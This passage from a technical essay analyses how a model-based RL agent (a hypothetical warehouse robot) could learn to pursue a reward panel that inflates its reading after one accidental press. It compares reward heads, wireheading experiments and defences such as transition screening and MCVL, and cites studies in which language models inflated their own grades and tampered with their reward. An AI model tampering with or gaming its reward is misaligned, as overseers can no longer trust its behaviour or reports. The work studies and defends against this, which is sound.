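With squared error, the head learns to predict the mean, which is 0.1. With absolute error, it learns to predict the median, which is 0. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If it switches at an error of 1, the 99 passes contribute a total gradient of $99p$ that lowers the prediction $p$, and the press contributes a gradient of 1 that raises it. These balance when $p$ is about 0.01.

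With an absolute or Huber loss, the reward head would thus learn almost nothing from the press, but it would also learn almost nothing from genuine rewards that are rare and large. Hafner and colleagues rejected both losses for DreamerV3 because they stall learning. With squared error, the gradient grows with the size of the error, and large targets can make training diverge.

Recent reward heads avoid this by treating prediction as classification. The head outputs a probability for each of a row of bins that stand for possible reward values. A target that falls between two bins is split between them. In MuZero, whose bins are at whole numbers, a target of 3.7 puts a weight of 0.3 on the bin for 3 and 0.7 on the bin for 4. The loss compares the predicted probabilities with these weights and ignores the values the bins stand for, so a reading of 10,000 does not produce a larger gradient than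 a reading of 10.

The size of the reading comes back in when the agent turns the probabilities into a number. After training on the 100 transitions, the head should put about 1% of its probability near 10 and 99% at 0. The agent can average the bins in raw reward units, which gives $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. Alternatively, it can average on a compressed scale and then undo the compression. DreamerV3's scale is

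$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),$$

on which a reward of 10 becomes $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$. The average on this scale is 0.024, and converting it back gives $e^{0.024} - 1$, which is also about 0.024.

The two published versions of DreamerV3 differ on this point. In the January 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues average on the symlog scale and then convert back. They give this formula for the value function and say that the reward predictor uses the same approach. In the April 2024 revision, the bins represent exponentially spaced raw reward values, and the head averages those values directly. MuZero averages on a scale close to a square root and then converts back, which gives a result between the two.

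| Reward head | Averages in | Prediction if the panel reads 10 | Prediction if the panel reads 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, April 2024 | Raw reward units | 0.1 | 100 |
| MuZero (Atari) | Roughly square-root units | 0.047 | 3.4 |
| DreamerV3, January 2023 | Symlog units | 0.024 | 0.096 |

For comparison, delivering parcels earns the robot 0.05 per step on average. The older DreamerV3 head would rate a step at the panel at about half of that, and the newer head at about twice as much. Judging how strongly an agent reacts to a rare inflated reward therefore requires checking the line of code that computes the average, not just knowing that the agent uses DreamerV3.

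This also applies to TD-MPC2. Hansen and colleagues train its reward predictor by classification on a log-transformed scale, because ordinary regression had made the earlier agent unstable on tasks with large rewards. A head like this predicts 0.1 or 0.024, depending on whether the code undoes the transformation before or after averaging.

The newer DreamerV3 head is more accurate than a head that averages on the symlog scale. If a shelf held a parcel worth 10 on one visit in a hundred, a visit would be worth 0.1 on average, but the head that averages on the symlog scale would underestimate that value by a factor of four. It would underestimate a tampered state by the same factor, so the protection it gives against tampering is a side effect of this error.

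Oversampling the press and better perception can both weaken this effect. If training draws the press 16 times as often as each pass without correcting for it, the press makes up 16 of every 115 draws, and the predictions rise to 1.4 in raw units and 0.40 on the symlog scale. Once the head can distinguish a press from a pass, it no longer has to average their rewards, and with enough training all three heads in the table would predict 10 for the press.

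### Why reward heads often miss rare rewards

Neither the number of draws nor the choice of loss guarantees that the head learns a reward. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) compared the rewards that DreamerV3 predicted with those it received on four tasks with rare, large rewards. The head missed most of these rewards unless they were easy to predict.

The reward head may miss rewards because it can't predict their timing exactly. In RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm receives a reward of 300 each time it finishes one of three tasks, in addition to smaller rewards along the way. The camera images make it hard to tell on exactly which step a block first touches the bin. If the head predicts the 300 one step late, it makes an error of 300 on two steps, for a total squared error of 180,000. If it predicts 0 throughout, the total is only 90,000, so missing the reward is penalized less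 than predicting it one step late.

DreamSmooth removes this penalty by spreading each reward over neighbouring steps before storing it. One variant splits each reward into nine equal parts, centred on the step where it arrived. The total reward stays the same, and the agent trains only on the smoothed rewards.

The most detailed measurements come from Crafter, where the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water or mining a diamond. Lee and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it exceeded half the reward (or half the smoothed reward, for DreamSmooth) on the exact step. The standard DreamerV3 reward head missed most of the rewards. Smoothing improved the prediction rate for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached.

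They also tested other explanations. To check whether rare rewards make up too little of the training data, they half of the time drew a sequence containing a rare reward. This helped on RoboDesk, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the reward head made almost no difference. Replacing the classification loss with squared or absolute error didn't solve the problem either, and absolute error made performance on RoboDesk much worse. Smoothing improved performance with all three losses.

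The averaging rule may explain part of the result. Lee and colleagues ran these tests in 2023, before the revision of DreamerV3. Suppose a reward of 300 is equally likely to arrive on any of ten steps. A head that averages in raw units would predict 30 on each step, and one that averages on the symlog scale would predict 0.77, which would look like a missed reward on any plot. The averaging rule can't explain most of the misses in Crafter, though. For a reward of 1, the two rules give 0.1 and 0.07, so a head equally unsure about the timing would fail the test under either rule.

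Later agents have probably reduced the problem without solving it. The revised DreamerV3 no longer underestimates uncertain large rewards, and Hafner and colleagues found that its new reward and value losses contributed to performance. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* reports similar benefits from predicting reward and return by classification. In MuDreamer, Burchi and Timofte train the world model to infer which action the agent just took, and they found this particularly useful when rewards are extremely sparse. But these gains are in task performance, which doesn't show how many rare rewards a reward head learns to predict, and none of the changes removes uncertainty about which step a reward belongs to.

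For the warehouse robot, a head that misses rare rewards is a safeguard that nobody planned. If DreamerV3 often fails to learn rewards that the task offers again and again, it may well fail to learn from a single press. There are several reasons not to rely on this:

- The misses were mostly on rewards whose timing was hard to see. A panel that lights up when the robot presses it leaves no doubt about the step.
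- The head may miss the parcels as well. In RoboDesk, DreamerV3 got stuck after learning the first task, and in a simulated earthmoving task it often dropped rocks outside the truck, because the head did not register the reward for dumping them inside.
- The value function may still learn from the press. That was impossible in the DreamerV3 that Lee and colleagues tested, where it learned only from predicted rewards, but the revised version and TD-MPC2 both use stored rewards.

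A builder who notices poor performance will try to fix the head by smoothing rewards over neighboring steps, which works equally well on tampered rewards. Spreading a reward of 10 over nine steps gives each of them about 1.1. The press becomes easier to learn, and the four steps before it also look rewarding, which leads the agent to the panel. Smoothing also makes the fault harder to spot because the largest reward in the buffer is now about 1.1. Any check for implausible rewards therefore has to come before the smoothing.

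Smoothing can also make a head predict rewards that don't exist. In Crafter, the variants that spread rewards both backwards and forwards in time did worse than the unmodified agent, despite their better prediction rates. Lee and colleagues suspected that the head now had to anticipate rewards and was raising false alarms. They tested this with one variant that spread rewards only to later steps and another only to earlier steps. The later-steps variant had fewer false alarms and performed best of the smoothed variants in this test, while the earlier-steps variant performed worst.

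### What the head attaches the reward to

If the head does learn from the press, it will associate the reward of 10 with something in its input, which might be the place, the act of pressing, or a display that shows the current reward reading. A single transition contains all of these, and the one that the head associates with the reward determines what the robot will later treat as valuable.

The major agents give their reward heads enough information to identify the action. TD-MPC2 predicts reward from the current state and the action. MuZero's model also takes the action as an input, and in Atari it receives the last 32 actions alongside the last 32 frames because an action doesn't always have a visible effect. DreamerV3 predicts reward from an internal state that depends on past actions and the latest camera image.

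A toy reward head shows how the credit can move. It has one weight for each of two features of the situation, "beside the panel" and "pressing", and both weights start at 0. It predicts reward by adding the weights of the features that are present. Training changes those weights by equal amounts until the prediction is right.

After training on the press alone, both weights are 5, so the head predicts a reward of 5 for simply walking past. The next ordinary pass brings no reward, so training lowers the weight on the place, and further draws of the press raise both weights again. With repeated training on both, the weight on the place returns to 0 and the weight on pressing rises to 10. When the head's inputs did not include the press, the 99 ordinary passes diluted the prediction to 0.1 or less. Here they make the head assign the whole reward to the press. More untampered data from around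 the panel is therefore a safeguard only if the head's inputs don't show what the robot did there.

If we add a third feature, a display that the robot can see and that reads 10 during the press, the passes still push the weight on the place to 0. But pressing and the display always occur together, so each gets a weight of 5. The head would then also predict a reward of 5 whenever something else made the display read 10. The robot would value the reading itself to some extent, so a different fault that raised the reading would attract it too.

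In the essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes discusses when agents that plan with learned predictions of reward, as the robot does, come to value their own reward signal. He argues that an unexpected reward gives credit to whatever is active in the agent's model at the time, which may or may not include the reward signal.

If credit goes mainly to things that happen slightly before the surprise, the reward signal itself is unlikely to receive it. For the robot, the approach and the press are then more likely to get credit than the display. But Byrnes bases much of his account on the human brain, and how far it applies depends on the agent. DreamerV3's reward head predicts a step's reward from a state that includes that step's camera image, so it can use the display if the display updates before the camera takes the picture.

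He calls the next consideration "Finders Keepers". Once something predicts a reward accurately, no error is left, so a later predictor of the same reward gets no credit. In his example, a person learns as a child that eating candy feels good and later finds out about the brain signals involved, but doesn't come to want the signals for their own sake. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. In the toy head, if pressing already has a weight of 10 when engineers install the display, the prediction is already right, so the display's weight stays at 0.

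The blocking argument holds for the robot during ordinary deliveries but not during the accident. By then the robot has learned that a delivery brings +1, which leaves no error for a display to explain. But nothing it has learned predicts a 10 at the panel, so the head can attribute the whole error to anything present, including the display if the robot can already see it. Blocking can help afterwards, because once the head firmly predicts the 10 from this panel, little error remains for it to attribute to readings in general. The robot would then seek reward at that one panel rather than pursue its reward signal in general.

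Finally, Byrnes suggests more tentatively that learning may favour predictors that are simple functions of the senses. If so, this would work against the designer, because a number on a display is a simpler cue than a parcel arriving at the correct destination.

Some agents make this even easier by feeding the reward back to the network. The network in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* receives the previous action and reward along with the image. A reward head with that input could learn that a reward of 10 tends to follow a reward of 10, which is true as long as the robot keeps pressing. Leaving past rewards out of the input and keeping any reward display out of the camera's view would prevent the head from learning to predict the 10 from the reward reading, but it could still learn to predict the 10 from the press.

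## Whether planning turns one event into systematic pursuit

After the press, the reward head may predict anything from almost 0 to 10 for the panel. The robot changes its behaviour only if the planner now rates the panel above the parcels, but a surprisingly small prediction is enough for that.

### How little predicted reward is enough

Let $p$ be the reward that the head predicts for each step at the panel. A robot among its parcels, 30 steps away, prefers the panel if

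$$0.99^{30} \times \frac{p}{1-0.99} > \frac{0.05}{1-0.99}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{0.05}{0.99^{30}} \approx 0.068.$$

This threshold is less than 1% of the true reading, so the head can underestimate the panel by a factor of almost 150 and the robot will still go. The threshold is low because a delivery brings +1 only once in 20 steps, whereas the panel yields reward on every step. Distance raises the threshold only slightly, to 0.14 for a panel 100 steps away. A robot whose head predicts the full 10 would set out from as far as 527 steps away.

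The earlier predictions for a head that can't tell a press from an ordinary pass fall on both sides of the threshold. After one press and 99 passes, only the revised DreamerV3 head, which predicts 0.1, would send the robot to the panel. If training oversamples the press 16 times, both DreamerV3 heads would, and the revised one predicts 1.4.

All this assumes that the world model expects the panel to keep paying. The buffer holds a single press, so the model might instead expect one payment, for example because the panel's light stays on afterwards and the head has seen a reward only at the moment it came on. The robot would then have to walk there, press once and walk back. That trip is worthwhile only if

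$$0.99^{30}\,p + 0.99^{61} \times 5 > 5,$$

which requires $p$ to be above 3.1. A head that has learned the full 10 passes this test too, but a head that predicts 0.1 or even 1.4 does not.

### What can still keep the robot with its parcels

A planner that looks fewer than 30 steps ahead and has no value function never counts the panel's reward. With a horizon of 31 steps, the plan includes one press, and the robot leaves its parcels if the head predicts a reward above 1.8 for that press. With a horizon of 60 steps, a predicted reward of 0.12 per press is enough.

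In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) observed the effect of the planning horizon in grid worlds between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Their agent planned by searching a tree of possible actions. One tile replaced all later rewards with the largest number the software could handle reliably, about $10^{16}$. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but agents tampered consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. Majha and colleagues don't report the horizon lengths or the number of runs. The agent knew the map from the start, except for the location of the legitimate reward, so the experiment shows what a planner can reach but provides little evidence about what it learns from an accident.

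Deliberately shortening the horizon would also limit the foresight the robot needs to deliver parcels. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a safe horizon for a related problem, planning that exploits errors in the world model, but the panel's reading is not such an error. Most current planners also have a value function, which brings rewards from beyond the horizon into the planner's calculations.

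Dreamer's training procedure further increases the chance that one accident leads to systematic pursuit. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer first trains its world model on a batch of stored sequences, then starts its imagined rollouts from the states in the same batch. Each time a sequence containing the accident is sampled, Dreamer therefore trains the reward head on the press and also trains the policy on imagined rollouts from the surrounding states. DreamerV3 uses sequences of 64 steps, so one sample supplies up to 63 starting points besides the press itself.

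The planner also needs a world model accurate enough to plan a route to the panel. The accident put at least one route into the buffer, but the model may still predict poorly along it. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that an agent can do well on a single task with a model that is accurate only along its usual behaviour. Late in training, most new data come from that behaviour, and predictions about other places get worse. A robot that has delivered parcels for months might have an excellent model of the belt but a useless one of the corridor to the panel. The poor model would protect the robot from systematic tampering only until exploration brought in fresh data from the corridor.

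Clipping rewards has a limited effect. If the designer clips them at 1, the most that a legitimate step can bring, the panel yields 1 on every step. That is still about 15 times the threshold, and the panel's estimated value from the parcels is 74.

A cap on the value estimates works better if the designer knows what the task is worth. With a cap of 5, the true value of delivering parcels, the panel looks worth at most $0.74 \times 5 = 3.7$ from 30 steps away, and the robot stays where it is. The margin is small, because the robot will prefer the panel again if the cap is above 6.8. The cap must also limit the rewards that the planner adds up along the way, or a search that reaches the panel will count a reward of 10 for every press. The cap doesn't help if the robot is already at the panel, because staying there looks worth 5 and walking back looks worth 3.7.

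Published agents have limits of this kind, but they are far too wide to matter here. The Dreamer 4 reproduction in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) has a reward head whose bins run from −10 to 10 on the symlog scale, or about ±22,000 in raw units. The value head in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) clips at about 58,700. The paper also tests a version with a tenth of that range on the compressed scale, which clips at about 905. This narrower limit would cut the panel's value from 1,000 to 905, leaving it worth about 670 from the parcels. On the simple game Catch, the narrow version did as well as the wide one, with scores of 1.000 and 0.997. A builder who knows the legitimate range can probably narrow the head much further without losing performance, at least on a task with small values.

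### The second visit

If nothing stops the robot, it walks to the panel and presses again. If the panel inflates the reading every time, the buffer now holds two presses that both read 10, and the second confirms the prediction. If the first reading was a one-off glitch, the second press reads 0 and is evidence against the first.

The correction can take hundreds of presses. Suppose the head's input includes the press, and the head predicts the average of all recorded presses. After one press that read 10 and $n$ that read 0, a head that averages in raw units predicts $p = 10/(n+1)$. For a robot at the panel, staying is worth $100p$ and walking back to its parcels is worth 3.7, so it leaves only when $p$ drops below 0.037, after about 270 presses that read 0. The robot leaves sooner with the other heads, which average on compressed scales.

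| Reward head | Empty presses before the robot leaves the panel | Empty presses before it would no longer set out from the parcels |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, April 2024 | 270 | 147 |
| MuZero (Atari) | 126 | 69 |
| DreamerV3, January 2023 | 66 | 36 |

With the revised DreamerV3 head, the robot presses 270 times without reward, walks back and doesn't return. It loses about 330 steps, or 16 parcels, including the walk in both directions. A real agent could need more or fewer presses. DreamerV3 puts the newest sequences into each batch, which should speed up the correction. Replay that favours high-return trajectories would slow the correction because it would keep sampling the original press.

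Ordinary model errors are corrected in the same way. *World Models* (2018) describes an agent that learned to put out an opponent's fireballs by a trick that worked only inside its learned model. A false reward that recurs is not corrected this way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model classified images by whether an agent had completed a task called Assemble-Nut, and it often reported success too early. The agent learned to collect these false rewards and never completed the task. This was not tampering, because the false rewards came from the vision-language model's own errors, but the agent kept receiving them, as the robot does at the panel.

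Many real faults lie between the two cases. Suppose the panel inflates the reading on only some presses. With a head that averages in raw units, the robot keeps returning to the panel if more than one press in 148 inflates the reading, and once there, it stays if more than one in 270 does. With the original DreamerV3 head, the robot doesn't set out for the panel unless at least one press in 37 inflates the reading.

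The same figures apply to a robot whose reward head gets no information about the press. The robot goes to the panel because the predicted reward there is high, and while there it occasionally presses by chance. If it presses on more than one step in 148, the average reading near the panel stays above the threshold. The robot can then get stuck there even if its reward head never learns which action produces the reward.

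### When visits multiply and when they die out

A simple recurrence shows the difference between an accident that fades and one that becomes a habit. It is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured its one parameter for a published agent. Suppose each visit to the panel causes $g$ further visits on average, meaning visits that would not otherwise have happened. If $v_n$ is the expected number of visits in round $n$, then

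$$v_{n+1} = g\,v_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_n = g^n v_0.$$

If $g$ is below 1, one accident leads to an average of $1/(1-g)$ visits, including the accident itself. If $g$ is above 1, the expected number of new visits grows each round. Even then, the visits that follow a particular accident may stop early, because the first few may happen to cause no others. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the number of further visits each visit causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

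| $g$ | Expected visits in round 10 | Expected visits in total | Chance that the visits die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | No limit | 82% |
| 1.5 | 58 | No limit | 42% |
| 2 | 1,024 | No limit | 20% |

A robot unharmed by one accident may therefore just have been lucky. With $g = 1.5$, one accident has a 42% chance of fading away, but the chance that at least one of two independent accidents takes hold is 83%.

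One can think of $g$ as the chance that the head learns the reward from a visit, multiplied by the number of trips the robot makes before the prediction fades. If the head learns from one visit in ten and the robot then makes 20 trips, $g$ is 2. If the head learns from one in fifty and the robot still makes 20 trips, $g$ is 0.4 and the visits die out. Changing the replay ratio could move an agent from one case to the other.

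In a real agent $g$ would not stay constant. If the panel gives reward every time, each visit strengthens the prediction and $g$ rises, until the robot spends all its time there and the growth has to stop. If the reward came from a one-off glitch, later presses go unrewarded and push $g$ down towards 0.

A builder with a simulator can estimate $g$. The builder takes two copies of the trained agent, makes each press the panel once, and sets the reading to 10 for one copy and 0 for the other. Both copies then continue to act and train, with the panel set to read 10 for both, and the builder counts their later visits. If the first copy makes four more visits than the second on average, $g$ is about 0.8. The test needs many runs, because with $g = 1.1$ most runs would show nothing alarming.

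### Planners compared with model-free learners

A model-free learner has no world model to search, so it has to pass the panel's value back along steps it has taken. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the press raises only the estimated value of pressing. The previous step gains value the next time the robot takes it, then the one before that, so the value needs about 30 walks along the same route to reach the parcels. Replay speeds this up because the learner can train on stored steps without repeating them. A planner can instead pass the value back through steps simulated by its world model.

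Existing planners are worse at this than the argument suggests. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a reward changes in one place. The environment has two goals, worth 4 and 2. The agent first trains everywhere and learns to head mostly for the better goal. The reward there then drops from 4 to 1, and the agent trains only inside a small zone around that goal, with no way to leave. An agent that plans well should now head for the other goal from everywhere outside the zone, even though it hasn't visited those places since the change.

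PlaNet (a forerunner of the Dreamer agents) and DreamerV2 adapted poorly in a version of this test that used a simulated two-jointed arm and camera images. Earlier work had found the same for MuZero.

Wan and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small grid world, using three planners that performed equally well before the change. Only the planner that updated the values of randomly chosen states switched to the other goal. The second planner updated only the state it was in, so its values outside the zone never changed. The third failed because it predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions still reflected its old behavior. They believe MuZero struggles partly for the same reason as the second planner, since it computes value targets only for states along the paths it has taken. A MuZero-like robot would therefore tend to spread the panel's value along the route of the accident first,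 much as a model-free learner does.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the poor adaptation of PlaNet and DreamerV2 to the replay buffer, which still holds many transitions with the old reward of 4 and so keeps the world model wrong. A smaller buffer would drop these sooner, but the agent would also forget the rest of the environment. They therefore delete old transitions only near new ones, using a learned measure of how many steps apart two states are. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better.

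These tests probably underestimate how readily a planner would learn an inflated reward. The agents had been trained many times on the old reward of 4, and the new data had to outweigh it. The robot has never pressed the panel before, so if its reward head can distinguish a press from an ordinary pass, nothing in the buffer contradicts the reward of 10. The old data would slow learning only if the head can't tell them apart, because the rewards from ordinary passes would then contradict the 10.

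In that case local forgetting would remove a safeguard, because as the robot spent more time at the panel, the buffer would discard data from earlier passes through that spot and keep the new transitions, including the tampered ones. The same rule would help after a one-off glitch, since it would discard the false reading sooner.

Other recent methods for faster adaptation carry a similar risk. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) modifies DreamerV3 to monitor its own prediction error and drop old data when the environment's dynamics seem to change. If a builder extended this rule to reward errors, the agent could respond to the first press by discarding the reward data it collected before tampering. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns on other grounds against discarding data too freely, because old transitions may still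 be useful and the size of a change alone doesn't show whether they are.

### Experiments with agents that can tamper

Two searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that follows a Dreamer- or MuZero-type agent through the whole loop, from an accidental press to a retrained reward predictor, a changed plan and further visits, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest experiments use model-free agents, and they show that an opportunity to tamper can ruin an agent's performance even when the agent doesn't pursue it systematically.

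Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common model-free method. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the task reward, it receives a reward for relieving three artificial needs, which grow over time and which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The extra reward on each step is the decrease in

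$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2.$$

In half of the runs, one otherwise useless action set all three needs to zero. Since the reward program reads the needs, taking the action is input tampering. With the tamper action, 2 of 80 runs learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs learned to solve it with the tamper action and 20 of 20 did without it.

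The agents could earn more reward by solving the task than by abandoning it. The decreases in $D$ add up to its starting value minus its final value, so an agent can't collect more than 0.75 per episode from its needs, however often it presses. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on each by solving the task and pressing once or twice. The trained agents earned about 0.7. In a simplified version of the task, an agent using an exact planning method also pressed once or twice and still reached the goal.

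It is doubtful that the trained agents were pursuing the tamper action. They had seven actions, so an agent choosing uniformly at random would take it on 14.3% of steps.

| Growth of needs per step; rescaling of the learning signal | Solved without the tamper action | Solved with it | Steps spent pressing, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160; on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160; off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
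| 1/40; on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40; off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

When needs grew slowly, the agents pressed less often than chance, and their other choices were also close to random. Metoyer suggests that an almost random agent already keeps its needs low by pressing now and then, so it collects most of the available 0.75, and the rare task reward has little influence on what it learns. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it shows that counting presses per episode is misleading, because an agent that fails has long episodes and presses many times by chance. A better way to monitor a robot for tampering is to count presses per step and compare them with the rate expected from random actions.

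With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs learned the task, and with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 did. Such a small penalty was enough because the presses were worth so little. At the warehouse panel, where every press brings 10, the designer would have to set a penalty of more than 9.93 per press to bring the net reward below the threshold of 0.068.

A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used an automated search to find a better set of needs. The search tried many candidates on two tasks without a tamper action. With the selected reward, all 20 runs solved DoorKey, and the mean success rate over all of training (the area under the learning curve) was 0.829. When Metoyer added the tamper action and trained new agents, the area fell to 0.136 and only 4 of 20 runs solved the task. Agents trained on the task reward alone did better, with an area of 0.286.

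Here too the agents ended up pressing less often than chance, on 7.9% of steps in the last tenth of training, although they had pressed more often than chance early on. So the tamper action first attracted the agents and then left them without a useful policy, whereas the robot failed by settling at the panel. The difference probably comes from the rewards. In Metoyer's design, a second press soon after the first brings almost no reward, while the panel gives 10 each time.

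Luo separates finding a reward from learning to return to it, a distinction the warehouse story tends to blur. The experiment compares three model-free learners on DeepSea, a grid in which only one long sequence of moves leads to the reward. Each run lasts 12,000 episodes. A2C adjusts a policy directly, DQN learns action values from a replay buffer, and Disco103 is a learning rule that an automated search discovered. Each table cell gives the number of runs that ever found the reward, followed by the average success rate at the end of training.

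| Depth of the grid | A2C | DQN | Disco103 | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 of 15; 0.889 | 13 of 15; 0.737 | 11 of 15; 0.517 | 100 of 100; 0 |
| 14 | 12 of 15; 0 | 5 of 15; 0.078 | 6 of 15; 0 | 75 of 100; 0 |
| 16 | 5 of 15; 0 | 3 of 15; 0 | 0 of 15; 0 | 32 of 100; 0 |

At depth 14, A2C found the reward in 12 runs, but none was succeeding at the end of training. In the terms of the recurrence, each visit led to too few others. The reward in DeepSea is legitimate, but a learner treats a tampered reward the same way, so an accidental press might often not lead to systematic pursuit in a model-free agent. It is less clear that this holds for a planner. One wrong move in DeepSea rules out the reward for that episode, whereas the robot can take a wrong turn and still reach the panel, and a planner whose reward head still predicts the 10 can plan a new route from wherever it is.

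Language models offer a contrast because their training usually involves no planning with a learned reward head. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) found that models inflated their own grades when those grades set the reward. In a 2024 study by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Metoyer cites, models trained on tasks with exploitable rewards later tampered with their own reward, so the behaviour spread by generalising to new situations.

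## Screening new transitions before the agent learns from them

A tampered transition that never enters the replay buffer can't retrain the reward head or the value function. The simplest screen compares each new reward with the head's prediction and discards the transition if the two differ by more than a threshold. Before the accident, the head predicts about 0 for pressing the panel, so any threshold below 10 excludes that transition.

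This filter also discards real discoveries. Suppose a forgotten shelf 30 steps from the belt holds a steady supply of urgent parcels that really are worth 10 each. The robot has never been there, so the head predicts 0 and the filter discards the transition. The head doesn't train on it, so the next urgent parcel is just as surprising and the filter discards that transition too. The filter can also discard ordinary deliveries if the head often fails to predict them, as DreamerV3's head did with many rare rewards.

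A more refined filter compares many readings of the same action. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, assume that an adversary replaces each reward with a small, independent probability $\varepsilon$. For every state and action, their algorithm uses half of the readings to set a lower and an upper cut-off. It then averages the other half, after moving any reading outside the cut-offs to the nearer one. With $M$ readings whose uncorrupted values have standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of this estimate is at most a constant times

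$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{M}}\right)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. This would work well for a scanner that misreads a parcel now and then. The panel, however, inflates every press, so all readings of that action agree on 10 and so does the trimmed average. The method also needs far more data than one accident supplies. At 95% confidence, its conditions require at least 650 readings of the same action in the same state, even if none of them is corrupt. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes a similar method that also has to wait for enough observations of every state and action.

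### Forecasting what the agent would learn

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method that screens a transition by how learning from it would change the agent's behaviour. MCVL is a practical version of planning with the current reward function. It can be added to any learner that estimates action values from a replay buffer.

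MCVL starts from seed data, a set of transitions without tampering. It uses them to train a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the observed reward for a state and action, and an action-value function $Q_\theta$. If the seed data included tampering, both would learn the inflated values as normal.

When the agent then records a new transition, MCVL compares its reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold $\delta_r$, the transition enters the buffer without further checks. If they differ by more, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains both for $l$ updates, one on the existing buffer and the other on that buffer plus the new transition. In practice, Opryshko and colleagues add the new transition to every training batch of the second copy, so that random sampling can't leave it out. The agent's own networks don't change during these forecasts.

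MCVL then runs each forecast policy for $k$ rollouts of $n$ steps and scores every rollout with

$$\hat G_n = R_\psi(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1},a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n).$$

This formula uses the agent's current reward model and value function, which MCVL freezes during the comparison. The policy's score $\hat J$ is the average over the rollouts. MCVL accepts the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the policy trained without it. Otherwise, MCVL discards the transition and resets the environment.

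For the warehouse robot, the press triggers a check because the reward model predicts 0 and the reading is 10. The copy trained without the press keeps delivering parcels and scores about 5. The copy trained with it learns to walk to the panel and stay there. The frozen reward model predicts 0 for every press, so this policy scores close to 0 over a long rollout. Because that is lower than the other copy's score, the press never enters the buffer.

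MCVL would also reject the transition at the shelf. The frozen reward model predicts 0 there too, so a policy that leaves the belt for the shelf scores close to 0. MCVL admits a surprising reward only if pursuing it doesn't make the agent lose reward that it already values. If the shelf stood right beside the delivery route, the robot could collect urgent parcels without delivering fewer ordinary ones, and the transition would pass. MCVL is therefore more permissive than the simple filter, but it can't distinguish a distant shelf from a panel. The observed rewards alone aren't enough to distinguish them, as the two mirrored worlds showed.

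### What the guarantee covers

Suppose each forecast policy's score is within $\epsilon$ of its true return, the discounted intended reward that the policy would actually collect. The difference between two scores is then off by at most $2\epsilon$. Opryshko and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. Both changes are relative to the policy trained without the transition.

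If the rollouts follow the true dynamics and there are enough of them to remove chance, $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the reward model's largest error, over all states and actions, in predicting the intended reward, and $\epsilon_Q$ is the value function's largest error relative to the true value of the forecast policy. Longer rollouts rely more on the reward model and less on the value function.

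For the robot, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a policy that abandons the parcels to go to the panel loses 5 in true return. Even if the reward model is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere, the value function can be wrong by about 5 for a policy that never delivers parcels, because it estimates the return from delivering them.

| Rollout length $n$ | Part from the reward model | Part from the value function | $2\epsilon$ |
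|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 3.03 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.83 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

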